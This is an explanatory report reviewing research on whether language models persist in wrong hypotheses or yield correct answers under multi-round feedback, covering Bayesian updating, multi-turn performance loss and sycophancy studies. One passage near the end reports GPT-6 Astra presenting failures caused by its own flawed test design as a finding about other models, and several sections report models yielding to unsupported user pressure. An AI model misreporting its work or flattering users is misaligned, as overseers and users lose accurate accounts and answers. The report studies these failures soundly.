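# Do language models abandon wrong hypotheses over repeated rounds of feedback?

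## What it takes to drop a wrong hypothesis

A language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. People increasingly use these models for tasks that take many exchanges, such as finding a bug in a program or a pattern in a set of measurements. The model proposes an answer or tries something, a person or another program reports the result, and the model tries again. The first guess is often wrong, which does little harm if later reports lead the model to a better one. Researchers disagree about how reliably this happens.

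*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a guessing game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised for human players in 1960. Each model was given three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposed further triples, and was told only whether each one fit. One of the paper's sample triples is 79, 43, 31. Suppose the hidden rule is that no number may be larger than the one before it, and a model guesses that all three numbers must be prime. It tries 80, 43, 31 and learns that this triple also fits, which disproves the guess because 80 is not prime. A model that revises its hypothesis might then consider the order of the numbers. It tries 31, 43, 80, learns that this does not fit, and is close to the rule. A model that patches its hypothesis instead decides that all the numbers must be prime except that the first may be even. It tries 90, 43, 31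 and is told that this fits. The patched rule now agrees with every result so far but is still wrong, and the model will never discover this by testing more descending triples of the same sort.

A *round* is one cycle in which the model answers, tests or acts and then receives feedback (many papers call it a turn). A *hypothesis* is the model's current account of the hidden rule, or of whatever else it is trying to work out. *Persistence* means keeping a wrong hypothesis after receiving evidence against it, and *recovery* means replacing it with a correct one later in the same exchange. A model that replaces one wrong rule with another has changed its hypothesis without recovering, and a score based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish this from keeping the original wrong rule.

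### What a model knows of earlier rounds

Unlike a human player, a model usually has no memory of earlier rounds beyond the *transcript*, a record of everything so far that software sends it each time it has to write a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the whole conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes text generation requests as stateless. Anthropic has a trial feature that stores the conversation between requests, but this only saves the developer from resending it.

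The wrong guess stays in the transcript with the evidence against it, and the model processes both whenever it writes. Anthropic notes that earlier replies in the transcript don't have to come from its model, Claude, so an experimenter can insert a wrong guess and see how the model responds.

The software around the model is called the *harness*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which passes inputs to the model and carries out its actions, from the evaluation harness, which runs the test and grades it. Together they determine what information the model receives, what it retains from earlier rounds, and when a run ends, for instance after a fixed number of rounds. If a harness trims old rounds to save space, it may cut the result that refuted a hypothesis but keep a summary that still contains the hypothesis. The model will then appear to be ignoring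 evidence that is no longer in its input.

### How fast a hypothesis should fall

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a result ought to change a belief. In words: confidence after a result depends on confidence before it, and on how much likelier the result was under one hypothesis than under the other. The rule is simplest in odds. For a wrong hypothesis set against the right one,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the wrong hypothesis were true ÷ chance of the result if the right one were true).

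The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor. If a model starts 80% confident in a wrong hypothesis and 20% confident in the right one, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the wrong one. If each round's result is four times as likely under the right hypothesis, each round divides those odds by four.

| Rounds of contrary evidence | Odds, wrong to right | Confidence in the wrong hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
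| 0 | 4 : 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 : 16 | 6% |
| 4 | 1 : 64 | 1.5% |

After one round the two hypotheses are equally probable, so the model may reasonably keep its original one. After two it should have switched, and by the fourth it has very little reason to keep the wrong one. These figures apply only if each round brings fresh evidence (running the same test again adds little) and there are only two candidates. Real feedback can also be much stronger or weaker. In the number game, a yes to 80, 43, 31 is impossible if all the numbers must be prime, so that one answer should reduce the model's confidence in that rule to zero, however high it was. A result that both hypotheses predict equally well has a Bayes factor of one and should not change the model's confidence in either.

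Some researchers measure models against this standard directly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how far sixteen pieces of evidence moved each model towards the truth, in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which a fourfold change in the odds is about 6. Claude Opus 5 moved least of the models compared, by 1.39 decibans on average, and a version of Qwen3 that answers without written reasoning moved farthest, by 4.37. Both totals are smaller than the shift from a single round in the table. By themselves, they don't show that the models updated too little, since the evidence may have been weak and a model that starts near the truth has less far to move. An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely, though it tested models that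 had only their initial training on text.

The 80% confidence at the top of the table can be reasonable even if the hypothesis is wrong. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. A model that states 80% confidence in its first guess in each of 100 games is well calibrated if about 80 of those guesses are correct, so it will still start about 20 games with a wrong hypothesis. If only 60 are correct, the model shows *overconfidence* of 20 percentage points. A model that is well calibrated at the start can also become overconfident in later rounds. If it still states 80% after two rounds of contrary evidence like those in the table, it is badly overconfident about that hypothesis.

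### Three ways to fail

A model can keep a wrong hypothesis because it never seeks evidence that could refute it. A *positive test* tries a case that the hypothesis says will fit, and a *negative test* tries one that it says will not. Which kind can refute the hypothesis depends on how it is wrong, as *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) explains for a version of the game that uses words. Suppose the hidden category is "animal" and the model has guessed "vertebrate". Every further vertebrate it proposes will get a yes, which both hypotheses predict, so the Bayes factor is one and the model learns nothing. Only a negative test, such as a beetle, can show that the guess is too narrow. If the model has guessed "animal" and the truth is "vertebrate", the beetle is a positive test, and its rejection refutes the guess. A preference for positive tests is therefore harmful only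 in some situations, but in those it can keep the model from discovering its error indefinitely.

The model may instead receive the evidence and fail to update. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs of agents (models that act through software tools) on tasks from eight scientific domains. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best of late 2026. In 53% of the records, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, which is the first failure again. In 68%, it gathered a result and carried on without using it, and only 26% contained a belief revised because of a refutation. These figures come from another model's labels of the agents' written steps, so an agent that changed its mind without writing that down would be counted as not having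 done so. The same doubt applies to *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), in which one research agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) measures belief more directly. The experimenters collected 100 simulated-household cases in which an agent's reasoning had neglected what it had just observed. They probed the agent's belief before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. Acting alone produced a strong, wrong belief about what had happened. The result then shifted the belief slightly towards the truth, but it remained wrong. The experimenters call this "belief inertia". Because they selected only cases of neglect, the finding describes how such failures unfold but not how common they are.

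In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents questions about gene activity in single cells, along with data files edited so that the evidence pointed to a different answer. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Each run started afresh, so the original answer did not come from an earlier round and most likely came from the models' training. This makes the case harder to judge, because Bayes' rule allows well-founded prior knowledge to outweigh a single odd dataset. But a scientist who distrusted the data would say so, and in most of the runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from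 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but prior knowledge seems to have got in the way when the gene names were visible.

Finally, a model can acknowledge evidence against its hypothesis and still act on that hypothesis. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing but still gave PECAM1 as its answer. Across all the Claude agents' runs with the supporting evidence removed, the agents stated in 35% that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. The multiple-choice format partly explains this, because the agents had to choose an answer. Adding an option for insufficient data cut the credit that agents earned for the old answer by more than half.

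*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) imposed no such format on its agents. In this simulation, an agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks while dealing with temporary hidden troubles, such as a congested port or a failing supplier. Every week it must write down what it believes is happening and then place an order. Deb and Krishnan compared the agent's costs with those of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Both received the same weekly signals, so the agent could not do worse simply because it saw fewer of them, but the program also had precise figures for how the simulated world behaves, while the agent had only a description. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 identified 84–88% of the hidden troubles, typically within a week. Their costs were scored on a scale where 1 matches the Bayesian program and 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores every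 warning sign. The scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23, and two of the four models scored below 0, which means they did worse than the simple rule.

Not all of that loss comes from sticking to an old plan. Some agents responded too weakly to a problem they had correctly identified, while others paid more for protection than it was worth. The result does show that an agent can write a correct diagnosis and still act badly on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the "knowing-doing gap". *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in a small grid world, changes in whether an agent's stated belief was correct explained only a small fraction of the changes in its actions. A test that looks only at what a model writes about its hypothesis will therefore miss some cases where the model keeps acting on a wrong one.

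### Yielding, and why one test is not enough

The opposite error is *yielding*, which means dropping a correct answer under pressure that carries no new evidence. If a user writes "I think you're wrong" and gives no reason, that message has a Bayes factor close to one, so the model's confidence should barely change. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) studies both errors, calling yielding sycophancy and its opposite stubbornness. It asks a model the same question plainly, with unsupported pressure from a user, with a passage that supports a different answer, and with both the pressure and the passage. The model should ignore the pressure and follow the passage.

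Testing for only one of the errors rewards a model for making the other. A model that never changes its answers gets a perfect score on a test of whether it abandons correct ones, and a model that yields to every objection scores well on a test of whether it accepts corrections. Real models show a milder form of the same problem. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models switched to an answer suggested by a user, and how often they switched when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. For half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

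| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Judged only on the user's suggestions, Opus 5 appears much more robust than the other model. The right-hand column suggests that much of this robustness is a reluctance to change any answer, including a wrong one. In the frontier models, instructions meant to reduce deference to users also made the models less likely to follow the better source, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87). Anthropic warns developers that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization" and advises them more generally to test cases where a behaviour should occur as well as cases where it should not.

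### The 2023 work on self-correction

In 2023, many researchers hoped that a model could find its own mistakes if asked to look for them. The early tests used models that are now obsolete. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticise and rewrite their own output for up to four rounds, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its own solutions in 94% of cases. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote itself a note after each failed attempt, consulted its latest notes on the next, and completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks. In the question-answering experiments, however, the agent was told after every attempt whether its answer was correct.

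Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested models without that outside help. When the experimenters used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to judge for itself, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of self-review. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. A request to review an answer contains no evidence about the answer, so a model that abandons a correct one in response is yielding, even though no user is insisting that it is wrong. None of the models in these studies was a *reasoning model*, one trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. Later training has improved on them in at least one respect. Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) found that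 models fine-tuned to look for evidence against their own guesses in the number game also became better at correcting their wrong solutions in mathematics.

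## The view that models keep their early mistakes

On this view, a model's first answer influences its later answers too much. Even when later messages supply the information it lacked or explain its mistake, the model adjusts its existing answer when it should work out a new one. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known statement of this view in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, concluding that models that go wrong in a conversation "get lost and do not recover".

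### A task revealed in pieces

Laban and colleagues took tasks that models usually handle better when they receive the whole instruction at once. They split each instruction into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several rounds. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later pieces mention his sister, his hourly rate, the target and, last of all, the melting. Given every piece, a model can work out that Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. If it answers just before the last piece, it will reasonably say three hours, and must then abandon that answer when it learns about the melting.

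GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the user. It had access to all the pieces, chose the one that best suited the conversation so far, and reworded it to fit. It also sorted the tested model's replies into seven types, such as clarifying questions, refusals and full attempts at an answer. A scoring program checked each full attempt, and the conversation ended when one was correct or when no pieces remained. The researchers did not tell the tested model that the details would arrive bit by bit. They read 200 of these conversations and judged that mistakes by the simulator had spoiled about 2% of them.

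The experiment covered 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in spring 2025. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving school arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. With 600 instructions and ten runs of each per model and condition, the total came to more than 200,000 conversations. In one condition the model received all the pieces in a single message, as a list, to check that the cutting and rewording had not lost anything. These are the scores, out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average on whole instructions:

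| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

When the reworded pieces were given together in a single message, scores across all 15 models averaged 95% of those on the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm. Scores fell sharply only when the same pieces arrived one per round.

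The paper reports an average relative loss of 39%. For each model and task, this compares the score with one piece of the instruction per round to the score with the whole instruction, so the models kept about 61% of their original performance. The caption of the paper's opening figure gives 35% without explaining it, and the published scores don't produce that number. Averaging them all before making the comparison gives a fall from about 67 points to 40, a loss of 40%. The introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%. The 39% follows directly from the table of results and is the safest of these figures to cite.

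An average can fall for quite different reasons. Suppose a model's success rate over ten tasks drops from 90% to 60%. It may have lost the ability to do three of the tasks while still solving six every time. Or it may still be able to solve nine of them, but each only about two times in three. Ten runs per instruction made it possible to tell these cases apart, using two measures:

aptitude = the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction

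unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly what a model achieves in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. When the instruction arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction about 50 points apart. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied greatly between conversations.

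Models vary their replies partly because they choose words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. With temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was only about 3 points when it received the whole instruction at once, but still about 30 when the instruction came in pieces, even though the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Laban and colleagues suggest that a tiny difference in an early reply can send the rest of a conversation in another direction. Splitting the instructions into fewer pieces didn't help much. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with as few as two pieces.

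### What an early answer does to later ones

The view predicts that a model does worse if it commits to an answer early. Laban and colleagues sorted the programming and arithmetic conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. In the other four tasks, the models nearly always answered in the first round, so early and late attempts couldn't be compared. A model that answers early has to fill gaps in the instruction with guesses. These stay in the transcript, where the model may confuse them with the user's requests.

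The answers show signs of this. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, each new attempt was longer on average than the one before, as if the model were adding to its old answer without removing the parts that no longer applied. Correct programs were also 27% longer than those written from instructions given all at once. The performance of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others. Their replies were a third longer than the other models' replies, so they could contain more assumptions.

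Timing alone can't prove that early answers cause the harm, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early in conversations that would have gone badly anyway. A better test is a variant in which the simulated user ended the conversation by repeating everything it had said in one message. The averages below cover four of the six tasks.

| Model | One piece per round | The same, then everything repeated | All pieces in one message, no earlier rounds |
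|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

In both of the last two columns, the user's final message contains all the information, but in one of them the transcript before it is full of the model's earlier attempts. With that transcript, GPT-4o scored about 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini about 18. Laban and colleagues present this variant as a possible remedy, but it also provides some of their best evidence that models keep their early mistakes. The comparison doesn't show which part of the transcript lowered the scores, and its length may have played a role. The practical advice for users is to ask the model to collect everything they have told it and to take the result to a new conversation.

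In translation, by contrast, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when German documents arrived two sentences at a time as when they arrived whole. A new sentence rarely makes the translation of an earlier one wrong, so the models rarely needed to abandon their early answers.

Some of the loss, though, comes from models neglecting material in the middle of the transcript rather than from keeping wrong guesses. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents in every round. By the eighth round, 20% of the models' citations were to that round's documents and only 8% to those from the second or third round.

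### When the feedback is nearly perfect

The simulated user in these conversations never tells the model that its answer is wrong. It only supplies the next detail, so the model has to notice the conflict itself. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes that difficulty. A model called the solver attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, a second model that knows the correct answer writes feedback, and the solver tries again with all its earlier attempts and feedback in its input. This continues until the solver succeeds or completes ten rounds. The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine sets of problems, including competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia and the multiplication of five-digit numbers.

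There were three levels of feedback. At the lowest, the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. At the next, it was given the correct answer, and a worked solution if one existed, and wrote comments on its own attempt. At the highest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comments using the same information. A filter masked each instance of the final answer that it detected in the feedback, so that the solver would not just copy it.

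The solvers clearly used the feedback, since better feedback raised their scores substantially. With the highest grade of feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with the bare statement. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA.

Even so, accuracy typically rose fast for the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a *target accuracy*, the score of an ideal solver that makes full use of its feedback. The target was below 100% where some of the feedback was wrong or unclear. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25% short of it on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA. Extended thinking gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a higher first-round score on AIME (about 50%, against 20–35% for the others), but its accuracy also levelled off well below the target.

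The researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the complete records of the two Claude solvers and label each failure as resistance to feedback, a fault in the feedback, or something else. Two people checked a sample and agreed with 96% of the labels. The table gives the share of unsolved problems that o4-mini attributed to resistance.

| Problem set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With extended thinking |
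|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 65% | 63% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72% | 72% |
| GPQA | 100% | 86% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

"Resistance" is a strong word for these labels, which cover any case in which the feedback was sound and the solver still failed to use it properly. A solver that keeps its first answer would count, but so might one that tries something new each time and lacks the skill to finish. Jiang and colleagues included a made-up form of arithmetic in which the solver had to multiply ordinary-looking numbers by the rules of base 16. No solver got above 20% on it after ten rounds. The target accuracy was also low, because the feedback was poor, but the solvers fell short even of that. Lack of skill seems at least as likely an explanation as persistence. In this report's terms, the experiment measures failure to recover, only part of which is persistence.

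On a multiple-choice question with four options, a solver that never repeats a rejected answer must be right by its fourth attempt. The solvers often did repeat rejected answers, staying with one or two options round after round. On GPQA, which has four options per question, Llama 4 Maverick was still at about 86% accuracy after ten rounds in which it was told only that its answers were wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tried to stop the solver from repeating answers by making its choices more random in each round, which barely helped. They then had it generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any it had already tried. This raised scores more, so repetition accounts for some of the shortfall. The model may be copying what is in its transcript. But scores still fell short of the target, so ruling out old answers isn't enough by itself.

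Tests of the obvious explanations for the shortfall also failed to identify its cause. Jiang and colleagues checked whether greater confidence in a first answer went with less improvement. They measured confidence by the average probability that the model gave to the words of its first response, and found no significant link with later success on five-digit multiplication. They also used Wikipedia page views to test whether models hold on more firmly to answers about familiar subjects, and found no consistent pattern. Models did not resist feedback much more on problems that needed more steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a common set of unusually hard questions can't explain the shortfall. These results don't rule out overconfidence altogether, since the probability of a string of words is only a rough guide to how firmly a model holds a belief.

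The design also doesn't test whether a solver would drop a correct answer at the first objection. The loop retries only wrong answers and keeps the correct ones, so accuracy can't fall.

### The same information in a different order

A model that fails after ten rounds of good feedback may simply find the problem too hard. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Meta, September 2026), Lin, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the early guess by giving a model the same information in different orders. In their opening example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes the memo for the board. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were written to impress a board.

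The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both more than a year old by then, on 290 short writing, planning and coding tasks that each start with an ambiguous request. Lin and colleagues compared a full version of each task with one that began with the clarified request and one that began with the ambiguous request.

| Order | Gemini 2.5 Pro, success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, success |
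|---|---|---|
| Full version | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarified request first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Pro scored 7 points lower and Flash 10 points lower when the conversation started with the ambiguous request than when it started clearly. These differences make up more than half of each model's total drop from the full version, and the rest of the drop appeared even when the conversation began clearly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of sensitivity to order may contribute, including a bias towards recent messages. But such a bias should help when the clarification comes last, and that order gave the worst results.

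They also scored each final answer for traces of the abandoned interpretation, which they call *old-hypothesis contamination*. A coding answer might acknowledge a corrected requirement, for example, but keep a function designed for the old one. With the ambiguous request first, the results differed sharply by type of task:

| Task | Success | Average trace score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
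| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

Lin and colleagues argue that an early assumption is harder to remove from a program because other parts come to depend on it. Another of their measurements fits this explanation. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but changed their answer in only 86.4%. In writing, they changed their answer more often than they acknowledged the correction.

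The trace scores are too low to account for most of the failures, though. Only 1.2% of answers produced from an ordinary transcript scored 2 or higher. Three quarters of the coding answers failed, but if the judge gave whole-number scores, their average trace score of 0.256 means that at most about a quarter of them contained any trace of the old interpretation. The models may have found many of the tasks difficult for other reasons, or the judge may have missed traces.

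The second possibility is a concern because the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models tested. A model that misses leftovers in its own answer may miss them again when grading it. The comparison between orders is more reliable than the trace scores, since the same judge graded all three versions, but a check by human readers would have made both more convincing.

Asking models to keep several interpretations open, rather than commit to one, has had mixed results. Lin and colleagues instructed models to maintain one, three or five hypotheses about what the user wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7% with one hypothesis to 19.1% with five, while Flash's fell from 22.6% to 5.0%. Asking for several hypotheses also produced the highest average trace score of any method, 1.029 against 0.177 for an ordinary transcript. Listing possibilities evidently does little good unless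 the model drops those the user has ruled out. Summarizing the conversation had a related weakness, since 62.5% of the time the summary presented an open question as settled.

In the most direct test, a rollback, Lin and colleagues told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild their answers from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5% and the trace score fell from 0.1 to zero, as one would expect if the models had been patching their old answers. But the researchers ran only 200 trials across all their supplementary tests, so the ten-point gain could be due to chance. They also don't present the instruction as a general remedy.

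### Whether the models misread the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops when a task arrives in pieces but dispute the reason. They argue that an early guess is sensible. Training rewards models for being helpful and often penalises evasive replies, so a model that lacks details answers as it would for a typical user. If the answer is wrong and the user simply adds another detail, the user seems to have accepted it, and the model builds on it. On this account, the model can still do the task but has misunderstood what the user wants.

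Liu and colleagues express this as a sum over everything the user might mean:

chance of a given response = sum over possible intents of (chance of that response given the intent × chance that the model infers that intent from the conversation)

They claim that the first factor stays roughly the same in a long conversation while the second gets worse. They add that larger models can't solve the problem, because the conversation doesn't contain the missing information. As evidence, they cite results from Laban and colleagues in which models of very different strength show a similar relative decline. They put that decline at about 60%, but that is roughly the share of performance the models kept.

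To test their account, they placed a mediator, itself a language model, between the user and the model. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. It follows rules that another model derived from examples of failed conversations and successful single requests. The table shows average scores over four tasks.

| Model | Whole instruction | One piece per round | With the mediator |
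|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The paper reports 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on whole instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1. The mediator recovered about three fifths of the loss. A summary and a store of retrieved facts, both meant to help GPT-4o-mini remember the conversation, raised its score by only 1 and 3 points, so simple forgetting is unlikely to explain most of the drop. The original finding also extends to a newer model, GPT-5.2, which lost even more than GPT-4o-mini did.

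The mediator's success doesn't settle the dispute, because the mediator both clarifies the request and hides the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, from the model that writes the answer. In one of their printed rules, Liu and colleagues even instruct the mediator to ignore the assistant's earlier responses. If old answers in the transcript cause the harm, removing them should help whether or not the model has misunderstood the user.

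Other results count against the stronger claims in the reply. By the last round of the original experiment, the user has normally revealed every piece of the instruction, and models that received the same pieces in one message did almost as well as with the original instruction. When the simulated user repeated everything at the end, the request was complete and explicit, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still did much worse than in a fresh conversation. Misunderstanding is even less likely in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, because a solver can hardly take "the answer is wrong" for approval. Some solvers still kept returning to rejected answers.

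The reply is more persuasive about the size of the effect. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, where the user explicitly corrected the misunderstanding, starting with the ambiguous request lowered scores by 7 to 10 points. When the user never objected, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 26 to 62 points on the four tasks that Liu and colleagues reused. The tasks and scoring differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that a good part of the original drop came from the simulated user's silence. Real users often complain about a wrong answer, so a test in which the user never does probably exaggerates how firmly models hold on to their guesses.

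Liu and colleagues also criticise the original experiment for revealing the pieces in random order, which could make a conversation incoherent, but the simulated user chose the order to suit the conversation. The large drop remained when Liu and colleagues put the pieces in a logical sequence.

### Newer models

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though a model can miss that standard for many reasons besides keeping an early mistake.

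A more relevant example comes from an earlier round of the same project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, although they were evidence of a flaw in its own first design. This is a single case, so it can't show how often newer models make such mistakes.

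## The view that models give up their answers too easily

The opposing view is that models give up their answers too easily, even correct ones, when a user merely sounds doubtful. Some of the best-known evidence for this view comes from Philippe Laban, who later led the experiments on instructions revealed in pieces. In the FlipFlop experiment of 2023, Laban and three colleagues let models answer a question and then asked "Are you sure?" Models reversed about 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to the summary in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

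Most later experiments use a similar design. A model answers a question, usually multiple-choice, and a scripted user then objects or suggests a wrong option, often for several rounds. The user never offers a fact or an argument, so a model that drops a correct answer is yielding to pressure. Many experimenters continue only with questions that the model first answered correctly, so its first change of answer is always for the worse. *Feedback Friction* retried only wrong answers. Neither design can detect both the abandonment of correct answers and the failure to correct wrong ones.

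### Nine rounds of doubt

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge gave the model no information about whether its answer was correct. After each question, they sent the same short message nine times in a row. The table shows accuracy on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, for the first answer and for the later round with the lowest accuracy.

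| Repeated message | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

When the researchers repeated 500 of the questions to Gemini without any challenge, its accuracy varied by at most 2.8 points, so the challenges caused most of the fall. Both models were small and cheap even by 2025 standards. In a variant with five challenges, each accompanied by a reworded version of the question, GPT-4o lost at most 5.4 points on a general knowledge test. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 80.4% to 50.0% when the message was "You are wrong".

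He and colleagues model these changes with two rates: the share of right answers that turn wrong in each round, and the share of wrong answers that turn right. If both rates stay fixed, accuracy settles at a level that doesn't depend on where it started:

long-run accuracy = wrong-to-right rate ÷ (wrong-to-right rate + right-to-wrong rate)

Suppose 10% of right answers turn wrong in each round and 4% of wrong answers turn right. Accuracy then settles at 4/14, or about 29%. A model that starts at 41% falls toward that level, and one that starts at 10% rises toward it. This may be what happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points under every message. Aimless switching can therefore look like recovery when nearly all the first answers are wrong. The long-run figures are less reliable. For Gemini under "Are you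 sure?", the forecast was 25.8%, but accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the nine rounds.

### Early and late lapses

An average over rounds treats a model that wavers at the first challenge like one that holds out until the last. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, proposed a position-weighted consistency score to separate them:

score = s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + s₃γ³ + …

Here s₀ is 1 if the first answer is correct, each later s is 1 if the model is correct in that round and 0 if it isn't, and γ is a discount between 0 and ½. With γ at 0.4, a correct first answer and four challenges, three patterns score as follows:

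| Answers after the four challenges | Rounds correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong | 3 of 4 | 1.62 |
| right, wrong, wrong, wrong | 1 of 4 | 1.40 |
| wrong, right, right, right | 3 of 4 | 1.25 |

The model that gives up its answer at the first challenge, then returns to it and keeps it, ranks last, behind a model that gives in at the second challenge and never returns. This is because, with any discount factor below one half, each round outweighs all the later rounds combined. The score therefore mainly measures whether a model keeps its answer at the first challenge, and measuring recovery also requires the plain average.

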